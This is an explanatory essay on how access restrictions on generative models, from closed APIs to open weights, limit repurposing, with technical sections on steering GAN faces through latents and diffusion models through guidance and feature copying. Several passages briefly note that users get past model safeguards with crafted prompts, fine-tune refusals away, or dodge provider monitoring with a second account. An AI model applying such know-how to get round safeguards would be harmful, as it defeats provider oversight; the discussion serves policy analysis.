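# How access restrictions on released generative models limit what others can do with them

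## What a released generative model exposes to its users

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video resembling its training data. Its developer decides how much of it other people can access. For example, a company with a model that generates photorealistic human faces can put the whole model online as a file, keep the file and offer a web page with one button that returns a random face, or publish only a gallery of finished faces. A company with a chatbot has similar options. In every case but the first, the company withholds something, which can affect whether outsiders can make the face generator produce the same face at seventy, teach the chatbot a language its developer ignored, or remove its refusals.

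Repurposing a published model means using it for a task or behaviour that its developer did not build or offer it for, whether or not the use is harmful. An access restriction is a technical or contractual limit on which parts of a model, its controls or its outputs a user can reach.

### Three kinds of model

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) treats a generative model as a learned probability distribution from which a user can draw samples. This definition covers every model discussed below. Given an input *x*, the model returns an output *Y* drawn from p̂(· | *x*), a distribution that depends on *x*. Because *Y* is sampled, the same input can give different outputs. The kinds of model differ in what *x* is and in how they draw *Y*.

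A generative adversarial network, or GAN, starts as two neural networks. One, the generator, makes images, and the other scores how real they look. The developer trains them against each other and afterwards needs only the generator. It takes a list of random numbers, often 512 of them, and turns the list into an image in a single pass. A slightly different list gives a slightly different face. There is usually no box in which to type a request, and Dobriban counts that as the striking gap between GANs and the models that followed, which accept a prompt and so can serve a particular need. (The line is not quite clean, since some GANs do accept a label such as "dog".)

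A diffusion model starts with an array of random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. A text prompt usually guides the steps. Many of these models, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed array and convert it to pixels only at the end. Because the image forms gradually, anyone with access to the intermediate steps can alter it at many points. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists OpenAI's GPT Image 1, by contrast, as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones.

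Language models are also autoregressive. They take text as input and generate more text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Dobriban gives the example of "encoded", which might split into "en", "code" and "d". At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores to probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

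### The numbers inside

All three have weights, the learned numbers that define the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in its 2024 report on openly available weights that these numbers determine which output follows from a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

Other numbers matter because a user can sometimes reach them without holding the weights. A latent is the vector or array of numbers from which an image generator produces an image: the GAN's random list, or the diffusion model's noisy array. Logits are the scores a language model gives every possible next token before they become probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

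exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With three tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the last logit makes the last token likelier at the expense of the other two, so a user who can alter logits can change what a model writes and leave its weights alone.

A gradient gives how fast some measure of the output, such as how broadly a face smiles, changes as each number in the model or its input changes. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the weights, and an outsider can use them to adjust a latent until the face smiles. Computing an exact gradient means running the calculation backwards through the weights, which users cannot do through a service that returns only finished images.

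Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with advisers from more than 30 countries, gives the example of training a general-purpose model further on radiological images. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can leave them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, without needing the other model's weights.

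### Levels of access

Bengio and colleagues also order the ways of sharing a model by openness, from allowing no outside queries to letting anyone download the model. The table below is adapted from theirs. The API in the third row is the interface through which software sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
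| Fully closed | See whatever outputs the developer chooses to publish | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Enter prompts in the developer's own app or site | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from other software; some APIs also expose token probabilities or logits | Claude (Anthropic) |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a custom version that stays on the provider's servers | Gemini (Google) |
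| Weights with licence limits | Download, run and change the model, subject to conditions on use | Llama 4 (Meta), BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights without use limits | Download, run and change the model for any purpose | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |

Bengio and colleagues gave GPT-5 as an example of hosted fine-tuning, but that example is out of date. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new training jobs on 6 January 2027. GPT-5 is scheduled to shut down on 11 December 2026. The table uses Gemini instead because Google Cloud documents supervised fine-tuning for several Gemini models. The Midjourney example still held in June 2026, when the company's *Community Guidelines* ruled out an API, with a few rare exceptions, and prohibited automated use under threat of a blocked account.

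The bottom two rows differ from the original, which separates downloadable models partly by whether training code and data come with the weights. Code and data help people reproduce or study a model, but the weights are enough to run and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence terms. People often call such models "open source", which Bengio and colleagues consider inaccurate for most of them. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence conditions and are released without their training code.

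Researchers who test models use a coarser scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model through an external interface and observe its outputs, without inspecting weights or intermediate computations. Grey-box access provides some further information; in Dobriban's example, the service also returns the probability of the output it has just produced. White-box access exposes the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same three levels and matches them to the access that outside evaluators might need under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An evaluator can get deeper access than the public to the same model.

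Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Filters that catch harmful requests or answers are often part of the system. Customers of a hosted service use the model through those filters, and may not know whether the model or a filter produced a refusal. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal behavior trained into the model but not the provider's filters, which stay on the provider's servers.

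### Why release is not the same as usable access

So far the ladder describes only what a developer makes available. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that someone who can legally and technically download a component may still be unable to use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware, hosting and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill a task demands) and utility (whether the model works well enough for the user's purpose, for instance in the user's language).

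Solaiman and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, show how much the first of these can matter. The model's 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight Nvidia H100 chips, which at roughly $25,000 each in early 2025 cost $200,000, excluding servers. Running the model at its original precision of two bytes per weight, with room for the longest inputs it accepts, takes twelve chips, which cost $300,000. Fine-tuning all of the weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which works out to more than forty chips and about a million dollars.

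Few hobbyists will run a model this large on their own hardware, but they don't have to. Outside companies served the same model through APIs at about $16 per million tokens of output, and anyone can rent chips by the hour. Smaller models need less hardware. Solaiman and colleagues note that a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer. Hardware is therefore a real barrier for the largest models, but it depends on price and size, and the developer does not control it.

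A closed model can be easier to misuse than an open one if it is easier to use. A good chat window lets people without technical training, including those with bad intentions, do technical work. Solaiman and colleagues point to applications that produce sexual deepfakes through a simple interface to an image model; minors have been both users and victims. The weights behind such an application may have been public for months before the interface made them usable by a schoolchild.

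A model's utility depends partly on the languages it supports. One comparison lists eight for Llama 3.1 and dozens for DeepSeek v3. A Vietnamese speaker can download all of Llama 3.1's weights, but the model won't support her language unless she or someone else fine-tunes it.

### Four tests for a restriction

Whether a restriction "works" can be divided into four questions: does it make a use impossible, make it slower or more expensive, lower the quality of the result, or keep the use visible to someone who can stop it? A restriction that leaves a use possible may still have any of the other three effects.

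How much the restriction on the face generator limits a user depends on what she wants. Suppose she has only the page with the single button. If she wants a smiling face and one face in ten smiles, she needs ten presses on average, which takes about a minute. If she wants a combination of features that occurs once in a hundred thousand faces, the restriction comes close to prohibiting it, at least by this route. If she wants one particular face first solemn and then smiling, the button doesn't help, because each press brings a different person. She might settle for two people who look alike, but that is a loss of quality. The company can also see how many times she has pressed the button.

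A restriction that prevents people from using one model for a task may not prevent the task itself, because another model may serve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Withholding a model's weights therefore delays some uses if the model is among the most capable, but may delay none if it is mediocre. NTIA built its analysis around a similar comparison, marginal risk, which it defines as the additional risk from openly available weights beyond that from closed models and other technologies.

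Access restrictions can increase the skill, time and money a project requires, and these increases affect some users more than others. A restriction that adds $50,000 to a project's cost will end most student projects but will not hinder a government.

Providers can monitor and revoke use mostly when they host the model. The provider of an API can identify its users, limit how fast they send requests and block them at any time, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. It can also retire the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, with an exception for safety and legal compliance, and as little as two weeks for previews. Retiring a model also removes the custom versions built on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. A customer who had trained one of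 these for an unusual purpose never held a copy, so could not keep it running. A provider's control is still incomplete. NTIA notes that users also bypass the safeguards of closed models, through cleverly worded prompts and through fine-tuning over an API, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that monitoring at high traffic is expensive and can fail.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ability to monitor use and revoke access. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, so nobody can recall the file. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from the large hosting sites still puts a significant barrier in front of casual users, though not determined ones. When an outside company serves an open-weight model through its own API, that company can monitor and block its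 customers, but the original developer cannot. This middle case tends to be overlooked when people talk only of "open" and "closed" models. Anyone applying the fourth test therefore always has to specify who can see the use and who can revoke access.

### What repurposing is for

A restriction that scores well on all four tests is not necessarily a good one, because much repurposing is useful. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an existing one costs far less, so small groups can have models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. NTIA cites Taiwan LLM, a project that adapted a language model to Taiwan's language and culture. The original developer need not have been interested in such a market or even known about it.

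Some research, including work on how a model computes its answers, often requires access to the weights. Outsiders who can examine a model can also find flaws that its developer missed, though Bengio and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed. Privacy is another reason to want a local copy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to anyone, whereas a provider that can see what customers type in order to catch abuse can also read or leak what honest customers type.

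The same freedom lets people fine-tune away a model's refusals and share the result. Bengio and colleagues also describe attackers who may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do either, but once one person has removed a model's refusals and uploaded it, everyone else can simply download it. Technically, removing refusals is much the same as teaching a model a new language, because both involve continued training on text the user chooses. A restriction on fine-tuning as such therefore stops both or neither, and a provider that wants to allow one and refuse the other has to look at the data or the finished model.

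## Steering an image GAN through its input noise

The face generator in the earlier example had a single button. Suppose the company now lets users type in the latent, the list of 512 random numbers that the generator takes as input, but keeps the weights private. The generator has no slider for age and wasn't built to edit faces. Around 2020, computer vision researchers showed that users with this access can still make a generated woman smile, turn her head or wear glasses.

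Diffusion models replaced GANs for most image generation in the early 2020s, and some newer products use autoregressive models. With either kind, a user who wants an older face can usually ask for one. But a GAN takes one input and produces an image in a single pass, so it is the simplest case for studying what users can do when they control only the input.

Most of the experiments used two published generators, PGGAN and StyleGAN, which both produce 1024 by 1024 pixel images of faces. PGGAN comes from *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) and has 23.1 million weights, which is small by present standards. StyleGAN, which came a little later, first converts the latent into a second list of numbers, then feeds that list into every layer of the network. *Hijack-GAN* (Wang, Yu and Fritz, 2020) reports that training one StyleGAN model takes a week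 on eight V100 chips and requires a high-quality set of face photographs, which is a good reason to reuse an existing model.

### Moving in a straight line

A latent can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space, so a user can change a face by moving its point. In the oldest method, vector arithmetic, a user averages the latents of some smiling faces, subtracts the average latent of some unsmiling ones, and adds the difference to the latent of any other face. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019) traces such "smile vectors" to a 2015 paper.

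In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), Shen, Gu and colleagues replaced the averages with a classifier's boundary and called the method InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces from random latents and scored each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, using a separate network they had trained on labelled celebrity photographs. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear support vector machine on the latents of 70% of them. This classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, which divides the latent space into, for example, a smiling half and an unsmiling half.

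Let **n** be the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary. The signed distance of a latent *z* from the boundary is then **n**ᵀ*z*, and InterFaceGAN assumes that the attribute score of the generated face is proportional to this distance:

score(*G*(*z*)) = λ **n**ᵀ*z*

To edit a face, the user moves its latent along **n**:

*z*_edit = *z* + α**n**

The score should change by λα, so a positive α adds the attribute and a negative one takes it away.

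The flat boundary correctly classified between 95.6% (for eyeglasses) and 100% (for pose) of the 6,000 extreme faces held back from training. On the remaining 480,000 faces, accuracy fell to 75.3% for age and 90.3% for pose. Some of that drop occurred because the labelling network is unreliable on middle-aged faces, but a flat boundary clearly describes age less accurately than pose.

The attributes also interfere with each other. When Shen and colleagues aged a woman's face, it tended to become a man's. The cosine between two directions measures this interference, and is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. For PGGAN it was 0.49 between age and gender, 0.38 between age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses. In *InterFaceGAN* (2020), a longer version of the same work, Shen, Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern in PGGAN's training photographs,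 where many of the older people were men with glasses.

The remedy is to subtract from the age direction **n**₁ whatever part of it points along the gender direction **n**₂:

**n**₁ − (**n**₁ᵀ**n**₂) **n**₂

Moving along what remains should age the face and leave its gender alone.

Straight-line edits also fail if the user moves too far. Beyond about five units from the boundary, the edited face no longer looks like the same person. Along any fixed direction, the coordinates of random latents follow a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one latent in a million lies that far out. The generator was therefore trained on almost no such inputs.

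The procedure so far needs only latents, the pictures they produce, and something to label the pictures. InterFaceGAN in this form was therefore already a black-box method that didn't need the generator's weights, although Shen and colleagues did not present it as one. Two extensions need more access. Moving StyleGAN's second list of numbers instead of the latent gives cleaner edits when the move is large, but the user has to feed those numbers in partway through the network. Editing a photograph of a real person requires a latent that reproduces the photograph, and the usual way to find one is to run gradients back through the generator. Shen and colleagues got poor results when they tried this with PGGAN, which tended to return a Western face for a photograph of an East Asian person. StyleGAN did much better, but only when they adjusted the numbers going into each layer. Someone who controls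 only the latent can therefore edit a generated face far more easily than a photograph of a real person.

### Hijack-GAN: measure, step, measure again

Wang and colleagues objected to moving the latent in a straight line, because the direction that adds a smile may differ from face to face and may change along the way. They proposed finding the best direction at the current latent, taking a small step, and then finding the direction again.

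The best direction is a gradient, and a closed generator does not supply gradients. Hijack-GAN gets around this with a substitute network whose weights the user does hold:

1. Draw random latents and have the generator make a face *G*(*z*) from each latent *z*.
2. Run a task model *M* on each face. A task model is any separate network that scores a picture for the property the user cares about. For attributes such as smiles, Wang and colleagues used a standard classifier trained on celebrity faces and threw out every face on which its confidence was below 0.9. They collected 100,000 positive and 100,000 negative examples for each attribute.
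3. Train a small network, the proxy *P*, to predict the task model's score directly from the latent. The proxy never handles a picture.
4. At the latent to be edited, compute the proxy's Jacobian. This is a table of gradients with one row per attribute and 512 columns, and the entry in row *j* and column *k* gives how fast the predicted attribute *j* changes as the *k*th number of the latent changes.
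5. Take a small step along the row for the wanted attribute.
6. Recompute the Jacobian at the new latent and repeat.

Writing *J*ⱼ for row *j*, and *i* for the number of steps taken so far, the update is

*z*⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = *z*⁽ⁱ⁾ − λ *J*ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾

Wang and colleagues rescale *J*ⱼ so that λ controls the size of each step. Subtracting a step lowers the attribute, and adding one raises it. Every step is computed on the proxy, so the user needs the generator only to turn a finished latent into a picture.

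The proxy's gradient is only an estimate of the generator's, and its accuracy depends on how closely the proxy imitates the generator. A proxy with three layers was enough to imitate PGGAN, but imitating StyleGAN took eight layers, more training data and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not memorise its examples. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that StyleGAN's latent space is more tangled than PGGAN's.

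### Holding the other attributes still

Following the steepest direction for eyeglasses may still age the face. Wang and colleagues therefore add a constraint. They put the gradients of the attributes they want to protect into the rows of a matrix *A*, and look for the direction *n* that solves

maximise *J*ⱼᵀ*n*, subject to *An* = 0

The condition *An* = 0 means that, to a first approximation, a step along *n* leaves every protected attribute where it was.

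As printed, the problem generally has no solution, because it puts no limit on the length of *n*. If some *n* meets the constraint and improves the target, then 2*n* also meets it and improves the target twice as much. The missing condition is that *n* has length 1. With that added, the answer is the same kind of projection that InterFaceGAN uses. The user removes from *J*ⱼ everything that lies along the protected gradients and rescales the rest to length 1. If the protected gradients are independent of one another, what is left before rescaling is

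*J*ⱼ − *A*ᵀ(*AA*ᵀ)⁻¹*A* *J*ⱼ

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the gradient for smiling is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for age, which the user wants to keep unchanged, is (1, 0). The inner product of the two gradients is 0.6, so a step of 0.2 along the smiling gradient raises the smile score by 0.2 and the age score by 0.12. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) from the smiling gradient leaves (0, 0.8), which is rescaled to (0, 1). A step of 0.2 in this new direction leaves the age score unchanged and raises the smile score by 0.16, a fifth less than before.

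The more closely the two gradients line up, the less of the edit direction remains after the subtraction. If they point the same way, nothing remains and the edit is impossible. With 512 dimensions and only a few protected attributes, however, enough usually remains. InterFaceGAN subtracts once, using the same directions for every face, whereas Hijack-GAN subtracts at each step, using gradients computed for the current face. Even so, the protected attributes stay exactly fixed only for an infinitely small step. Each real step changes them slightly, and recomputing the direction does not reverse the change.

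### How far forty steps go

In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues took 40 steps of length 0.2, for a total path length of 8. Nearly all random latents with 512 coordinates have a length close to √512, or about 22.6, and two of them lie about 32 apart. The edited face's latent is therefore at most a quarter as far from the original latent as a random face's latent would be.

If a latent moves a distance of 8 in a straight line perpendicular to its starting vector, its new length is √(512 + 64) = 24, which is close to normal. But its coordinate along that line has moved by eight standard deviations, well past the five at which InterFaceGAN's faces stopped looking like the same person. A curved path of the same length spreads the movement over several directions and ends less than 8 from its start, which may be part of why Hijack-GAN damages the pictures less.

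### What the experiments found

On PGGAN, moving in a straight line, as InterFaceGAN does, worked nearly as well as Hijack-GAN. Hijack-GAN distorted the face less when it changed smiles or age, but the two methods performed about equally on eyeglasses and gender. The difference was clearer on StyleGAN, where InterFaceGAN changed the person's age when it added glasses and the hair colour when it changed the smile. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that computes the gradient once, at the starting latent, and keeps moving in that direction. It failed to edit smiles on StyleGAN at all. Since it differs from Hijack-GAN only in never recomputing the gradient, this is good evidence that recomputing matters on StyleGAN.

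The next test followed 2,500 paths for each of seven attributes on StyleGAN. Hijack-GAN moved most target scores faster than InterFaceGAN, and its lead was largest on rare attributes such as blond hair and pale skin. With the constraint on, it also had the highest ratio of target change to change in everything else for almost all seven attributes.

They measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Software runs two sets of images, usually real photographs and generated ones, through an image-recognition network and records the features it computes. The software then compares the two sets by the averages of their features and how those features vary together. A lower FID is better, and two sets with identical statistics score zero. The unedited StyleGAN faces scored 11.14. When the methods had to keep other attributes constant, the edited faces scored 14.90 with Hijack-GAN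 and 21.46 with InterFaceGAN. Without that requirement, they scored 23.79 and 26.70, respectively.

Those figures need two cautions. First, the starting score is poor, at more than double the 5.04 reported in the StyleGAN paper. Wang and colleagues call it "slightly worse" and got it because they skipped a step that normalises the latents, following the InterFaceGAN paper. Second, FID compares whole collections of images. A thousand flawless pictures of people in glasses would score badly against photographs in which most people wear none, and a method that barely changed anything would score well. FID is persuasive here only because Hijack-GAN also did better on the amount of change.

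Smoothness showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues generated pairs of images from points a tiny distance apart on each path and measured how different the images looked, using 600,000 images per attribute. When other attributes were free to change, the two methods were about equally smooth on both generators. The table gives the results for StyleGAN with other attributes held fixed; lower values mean smoother changes.

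| Attribute edited | InterFaceGAN | Hijack-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 80.46 | 57.23 |
| Gender | 81.52 | 71.67 |
| Smile | 92.75 | 78.18 |
| Age | 83.51 | 55.41 |

Wang and colleagues also measured how well each method's direction predicted the change in the attribute score from one step to the next. Hijack-GAN's average error was lower for eyeglasses, gender and age but higher for smiles, at 2.03 against 1.55. They attribute the higher error to having discarded ambiguous faces, which left the proxy with few training examples from the region where an unsmiling face becomes a smiling one.

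Whether a curved path is worth the added complexity seems to depend on the generator and the edit. Jahanian and colleagues tried both straight and curved paths on BigGAN, a generator of animals and objects, to zoom, shift and brighten its pictures. The two did about equally well. The straight path zoomed less than they asked for but kept the picture more realistic. A later method, IALS, mixes the two ideas. According to the survey *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (2022), each step combines one direction common to all faces with another specific to the face being edited.

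### From smiles to head pose

The user can control something other than a smile by swapping the task model and training a new proxy. Wang and colleagues used HopeNet, an existing network that estimates head angles, and took 1,000 steps of 0.01. They could turn a generated face from side to side and tilt it up and down, while holding four attributes and the other angle fixed. The pictures developed flaws past a certain angle. Wang and colleagues showed example pictures but gave no success rate.

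They then used a face detector that locates the nose and the corners of the mouth, and moved those points one at a time. This is harder because a point on the face is a local property and the detector's errors matter more. The directions that move these points also overlap with the directions for other attributes. The direction that moved the mouth had a cosine of 0.296 with the direction for smiling, compared with 0.035 for gender. The direction that moved the nose had a cosine of 0.50 with the direction for turning the head, which makes sense because turning the head also moves the nose.

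### The limit set by the training photographs

Wang and colleagues found it almost impossible to tilt a head towards its shoulder, a movement called roll, and they could not move the eyes. Both controls failed because the two generators were trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs whose preparation left almost no variation of either kind.

*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* describes how the training photographs are cropped. Software uses the positions of the two eyes and the two corners of the mouth to cut out a square rotated to match the face, so a head that was tilted in the original appears upright. The centre of the square lies below the midpoint between the eyes by a tenth of the distance from eyes to mouth, and the square's side is at least 3.6 times that distance, so the midpoint between the eyes is never more than about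 3% of the picture's width from the centre. A generator trained on such pictures does not learn to produce tilted heads, and no choice of latent will make it produce one.

Jahanian and colleagues measured the same limit across 100 of BigGAN's image categories. The more the training photographs of a category varied in some property, the further they could push that property. The correlation was weak to moderate, at 0.59 for brightness and between 0.28 and 0.39 for zoom and position. They could turn a red sports car blue but could not recolour a fire engine or rotate a pizza. Laptops, which appear at many sizes in the training photographs, changed size more readily than robins did. They had the weights and ran gradients through the generator, but the limit remained as long as they left the weights unchanged. They widened the range for small models of handwritten digits by adding shifted and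 resized copies to the training images, but that requires retraining the generator.

The training photographs limit what a GAN can draw, but only loosely. StyleGAN produced green faces for Jahanian and colleagues, although nobody in its training photographs was green. PGGAN could draw faces in profile and many kinds of face with glasses after training on only a few such examples. Training on different photographs also changes the limit. When Shen and colleagues made faces younger, a StyleGAN trained on a more varied collection turned them into children, but PGGAN could not. A developer who trains on narrow data therefore restricts later uses in a way that no choice of input can undo, and makes the model less useful to everyone.

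### What "black-box" assumed

Wang and colleagues conclude that a GAN's owner should think about unintended uses before a full release, because people can redirect the model even without its weights. That is true only if they have a task model and can choose any latent and see the resulting face, hundreds of thousands of times. Wang and colleagues worked with generators that were already public and chose not to use their internals, so their experiments do not test the method against a company's server.

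The method requires access to the latents but not to the weights. If the server draws each random latent itself and returns only the image, users can request more images but cannot submit an edited latent or collect the pairs of latents and scores needed to train a proxy.

Some services accept a seed, a whole number from which the server generates the latent. A user who knows how the server does this can compute the latent for every seed and train a proxy, but she can only request latents that some seed produces. Searching for a seed whose latent is close to the one she wants is impractical in 512 dimensions, because the nearest of a million random latents will typically still be about 28 away, compared with 32 for one picked at random. She can therefore use the proxy to choose seeds that give smiling faces before requesting the images, but she cannot edit a particular face to make it smile.

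A limit on the number of queries is a weaker restriction. At one picture a second, a user can collect 200,000 pictures in a little over two days. The method needs more than that, because it requires equal numbers of faces with and without the attribute. If one face in fifty is bald, collecting 100,000 bald faces takes about five million pictures. But a cruder method may need very few examples. *FAST* (Panda and AP, 2023) located an unwanted feature in the latent spaces of two GANs from fewer than 100 pictures that a user had marked. It did this to filter out faces with that feature before anyone saw them, but the result suggests that a user who wants the feature may be able to find a rough direction for it just as easily. A cap low enough to prevent this would also stop many honest customers.

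The generator's owner doesn't control the task model. Face classifiers and pose estimators are easy to download, and people can label images themselves if the property is unusual. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 badly generated PGGAN faces by hand and found a direction that repaired them.

A company that does accept latents can still watch for editing. The queries that train the proxy are hard to detect because they look like any other bulk request for random faces. The edit itself is easier to detect, because the user has to submit two latents no more than 8 apart to get a before and an after picture, and two random latents are almost never that close. The user can hide this pattern by sending the second request from another account.

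## Steering a diffusion model with and without its internals

Most methods for steering a diffusion model change the image between the steps that produce it. A customer who receives only finished images can steer the model only through text prompts, uploaded pictures and repeated attempts.

### The sampling loop

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real images and teaching a network to predict the noise. Lin, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Ctrl-X*, write the noisy image at step *t* as

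*x*ₜ = √αₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε

where *x*₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise, and αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises. Generation runs in the other direction. It starts from pure noise and repeats three operations:

1. The network takes the current array *x*ₜ, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise ε̂.
2. Software removes that noise to estimate the finished image: *x̂*₀ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − αₜ) ε̂) / √αₜ.
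3. Software puts a smaller amount of the same noise back: *x*ₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ *x̂*₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) ε̂.

For example, one number in the array might currently be 1.1, with αₜ = 0.36 and αₜ₋₁ = 0.64. If the network predicts noise of 1, the estimate of the finished value is (1.1 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.5, and the next value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0.

This version of the loop adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the prompt and that noise fully determine the image. Other versions add a little new noise at each step. A user can intervene at several points.

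| Point of control | What a user can do there | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Describe the image | Any text-to-image service |
| Seed | Repeat an image or request a different one | A service that accepts seeds, or the weights |
| Starting noise | Edit the array that the loop begins with | A service that accepts arrays, or the weights |
| Intermediate image | Change the array between steps | Control of the loop |
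| Internal features | Copy layout or style from another picture | Normally the weights |
| Gradients | Find the small change that most improves the result | Normally the weights |

OpenAI's hosted service lets customers set the prompt and some controls that appear in none of the other rows. Its *image generation* guide lists quality, size, format and compression for GPT-Image-2.6, and a "complexity" field that controls how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI's sample response to an image request contains the picture, a revised prompt, the settings and token counts, but no seed or latent. The revised prompt suggests that the text reaching the model may differ from what the customer typed. An autoregressive model such as OpenAI's earlier GPT Image 1 has no array of starting noise to expose.

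### Guidance

Guidance means changing the sampling steps so that the image meets an added condition. Suppose a user scores finished images with a reward *r*, such as the output of an aesthetic predictor or of a classifier that detects glasses. She wants high-reward images to come up more often, but they must still be plausible for her prompt *y*.

Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, express this by multiplying the model's probability for each image by exp(*r*/β) and rescaling. A smaller β favours high rewards more strongly. To sample from the new distribution, the user moves the array at each step according to

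∇ log *p*ₜ(*x*ₜ | *y*) + ∇ log E[exp(*r*(*x*₀, *y*)/β) | *x*ₜ, *y*]

The first term, which the model already supplies, is the direction in which a small change makes the array more plausible. It equals the predicted noise, negated and rescaled. The second term is the guidance. The expectation E averages over all the finished images the current array could become, and the gradient ∇ gives the change to the array that raises this average fastest.

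The reward applies to a finished image, but the correction applies to the intermediate array *x*ₜ, which changes at every step. The user therefore has to read the array, compute the correction and apply it before the next step. In the example above, a correction that lowers the predicted noise from 1 to 0.85 raises the estimated final value from 0.5 to 0.7 and the next value from 1.0 to 1.07. The network then makes its next prediction from 1.07. A customer of a hosted service receives *x*₀ after the last step, too late to make these corrections.

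Nobody can compute the average exactly, so a common shortcut is to use the reward of *x̂*₀, the current estimate of the finished image. The network produced *x̂*₀ from *x*ₜ, so finding the gradient requires the weights. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the shortcut is also biased. Finishing several images from the same *x*ₜ and averaging their rewards avoids the bias but takes much more memory.

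Guidance is also hard to tune. When Ouyang and colleagues guided images towards a high PickScore, a model's estimate of human preference, weak guidance changed almost nothing and strong guidance produced visible artefacts. They attribute this to gradients that raise the score without improving the picture. In single-step generation with SDXL-Turbo, the average PickScore was 22.14 without guidance, 22.34 with the shortcut and 21.84 with gradients run back through the sampling process.

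The paper's solution, a small network trained to predict the averaged reward directly, reached 23.08. It took 92 GPU hours to train, compared with 234 and 4,800 for two methods that fine-tune the image model. But a single step is a hard test for ordinary guidance, which gets only one chance to correct the array.

Most text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance, which needs neither a reward nor gradients. At each step, software runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. This works only for conditions that the developer trained the model to accept.

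### Copying features from other pictures

Ctrl-X controls layout and appearance without guidance or training. The user supplies two pictures, such as a wireframe of a horse for structure and a photograph of another horse for appearance. At each step where the control is on, the software adds noise to both pictures to match the current level, runs them through the diffusion network and records the network's internal features.

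It then makes two changes to the image being generated. To fix the layout, it replaces some of the features with those of the structure picture, along with the attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image relates to every other part. To transfer the appearance, it matches each position in the new image to similar positions in the appearance picture and computes a weighted mean *M* and standard deviation *S* of the features there. The new image's features *h* become

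*S* ⊙ *h* + *M*

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Because the matching is done position by position, the mane takes its colour from the other horse's mane and not from the grass.

On one H100 chip, Ctrl-X took 10.9 seconds per image and 11.5 gibibytes of memory. FreeControl, which uses guidance on the same model, took 378.9 seconds, mostly for preparation before sampling, and 44.3 gibibytes. ControlNet and IP-Adapter, two add-ons used together, took 6.2 seconds, but they must be trained first.

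Lin and colleagues tested the methods on 256 pairs of pictures, including some whose structure picture was an unusual input such as a 3D mesh or point cloud. On those unusual inputs, FreeControl preserved the layout better (a distance of 0.089 from the structure picture, against 0.109 for Ctrl-X), but Ctrl-X matched the appearance better (a similarity of 0.676, against 0.567). Ctrl-X can fail when the subject of the appearance picture is small, because the feature maps are too coarse to isolate the subject.

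Avoiding gradients makes Ctrl-X fast, but it still requires full access to the network. The user has to overwrite numbers between layers at many steps, and an API that takes a prompt and returns an image does not allow this.

### Searching for better starting noise

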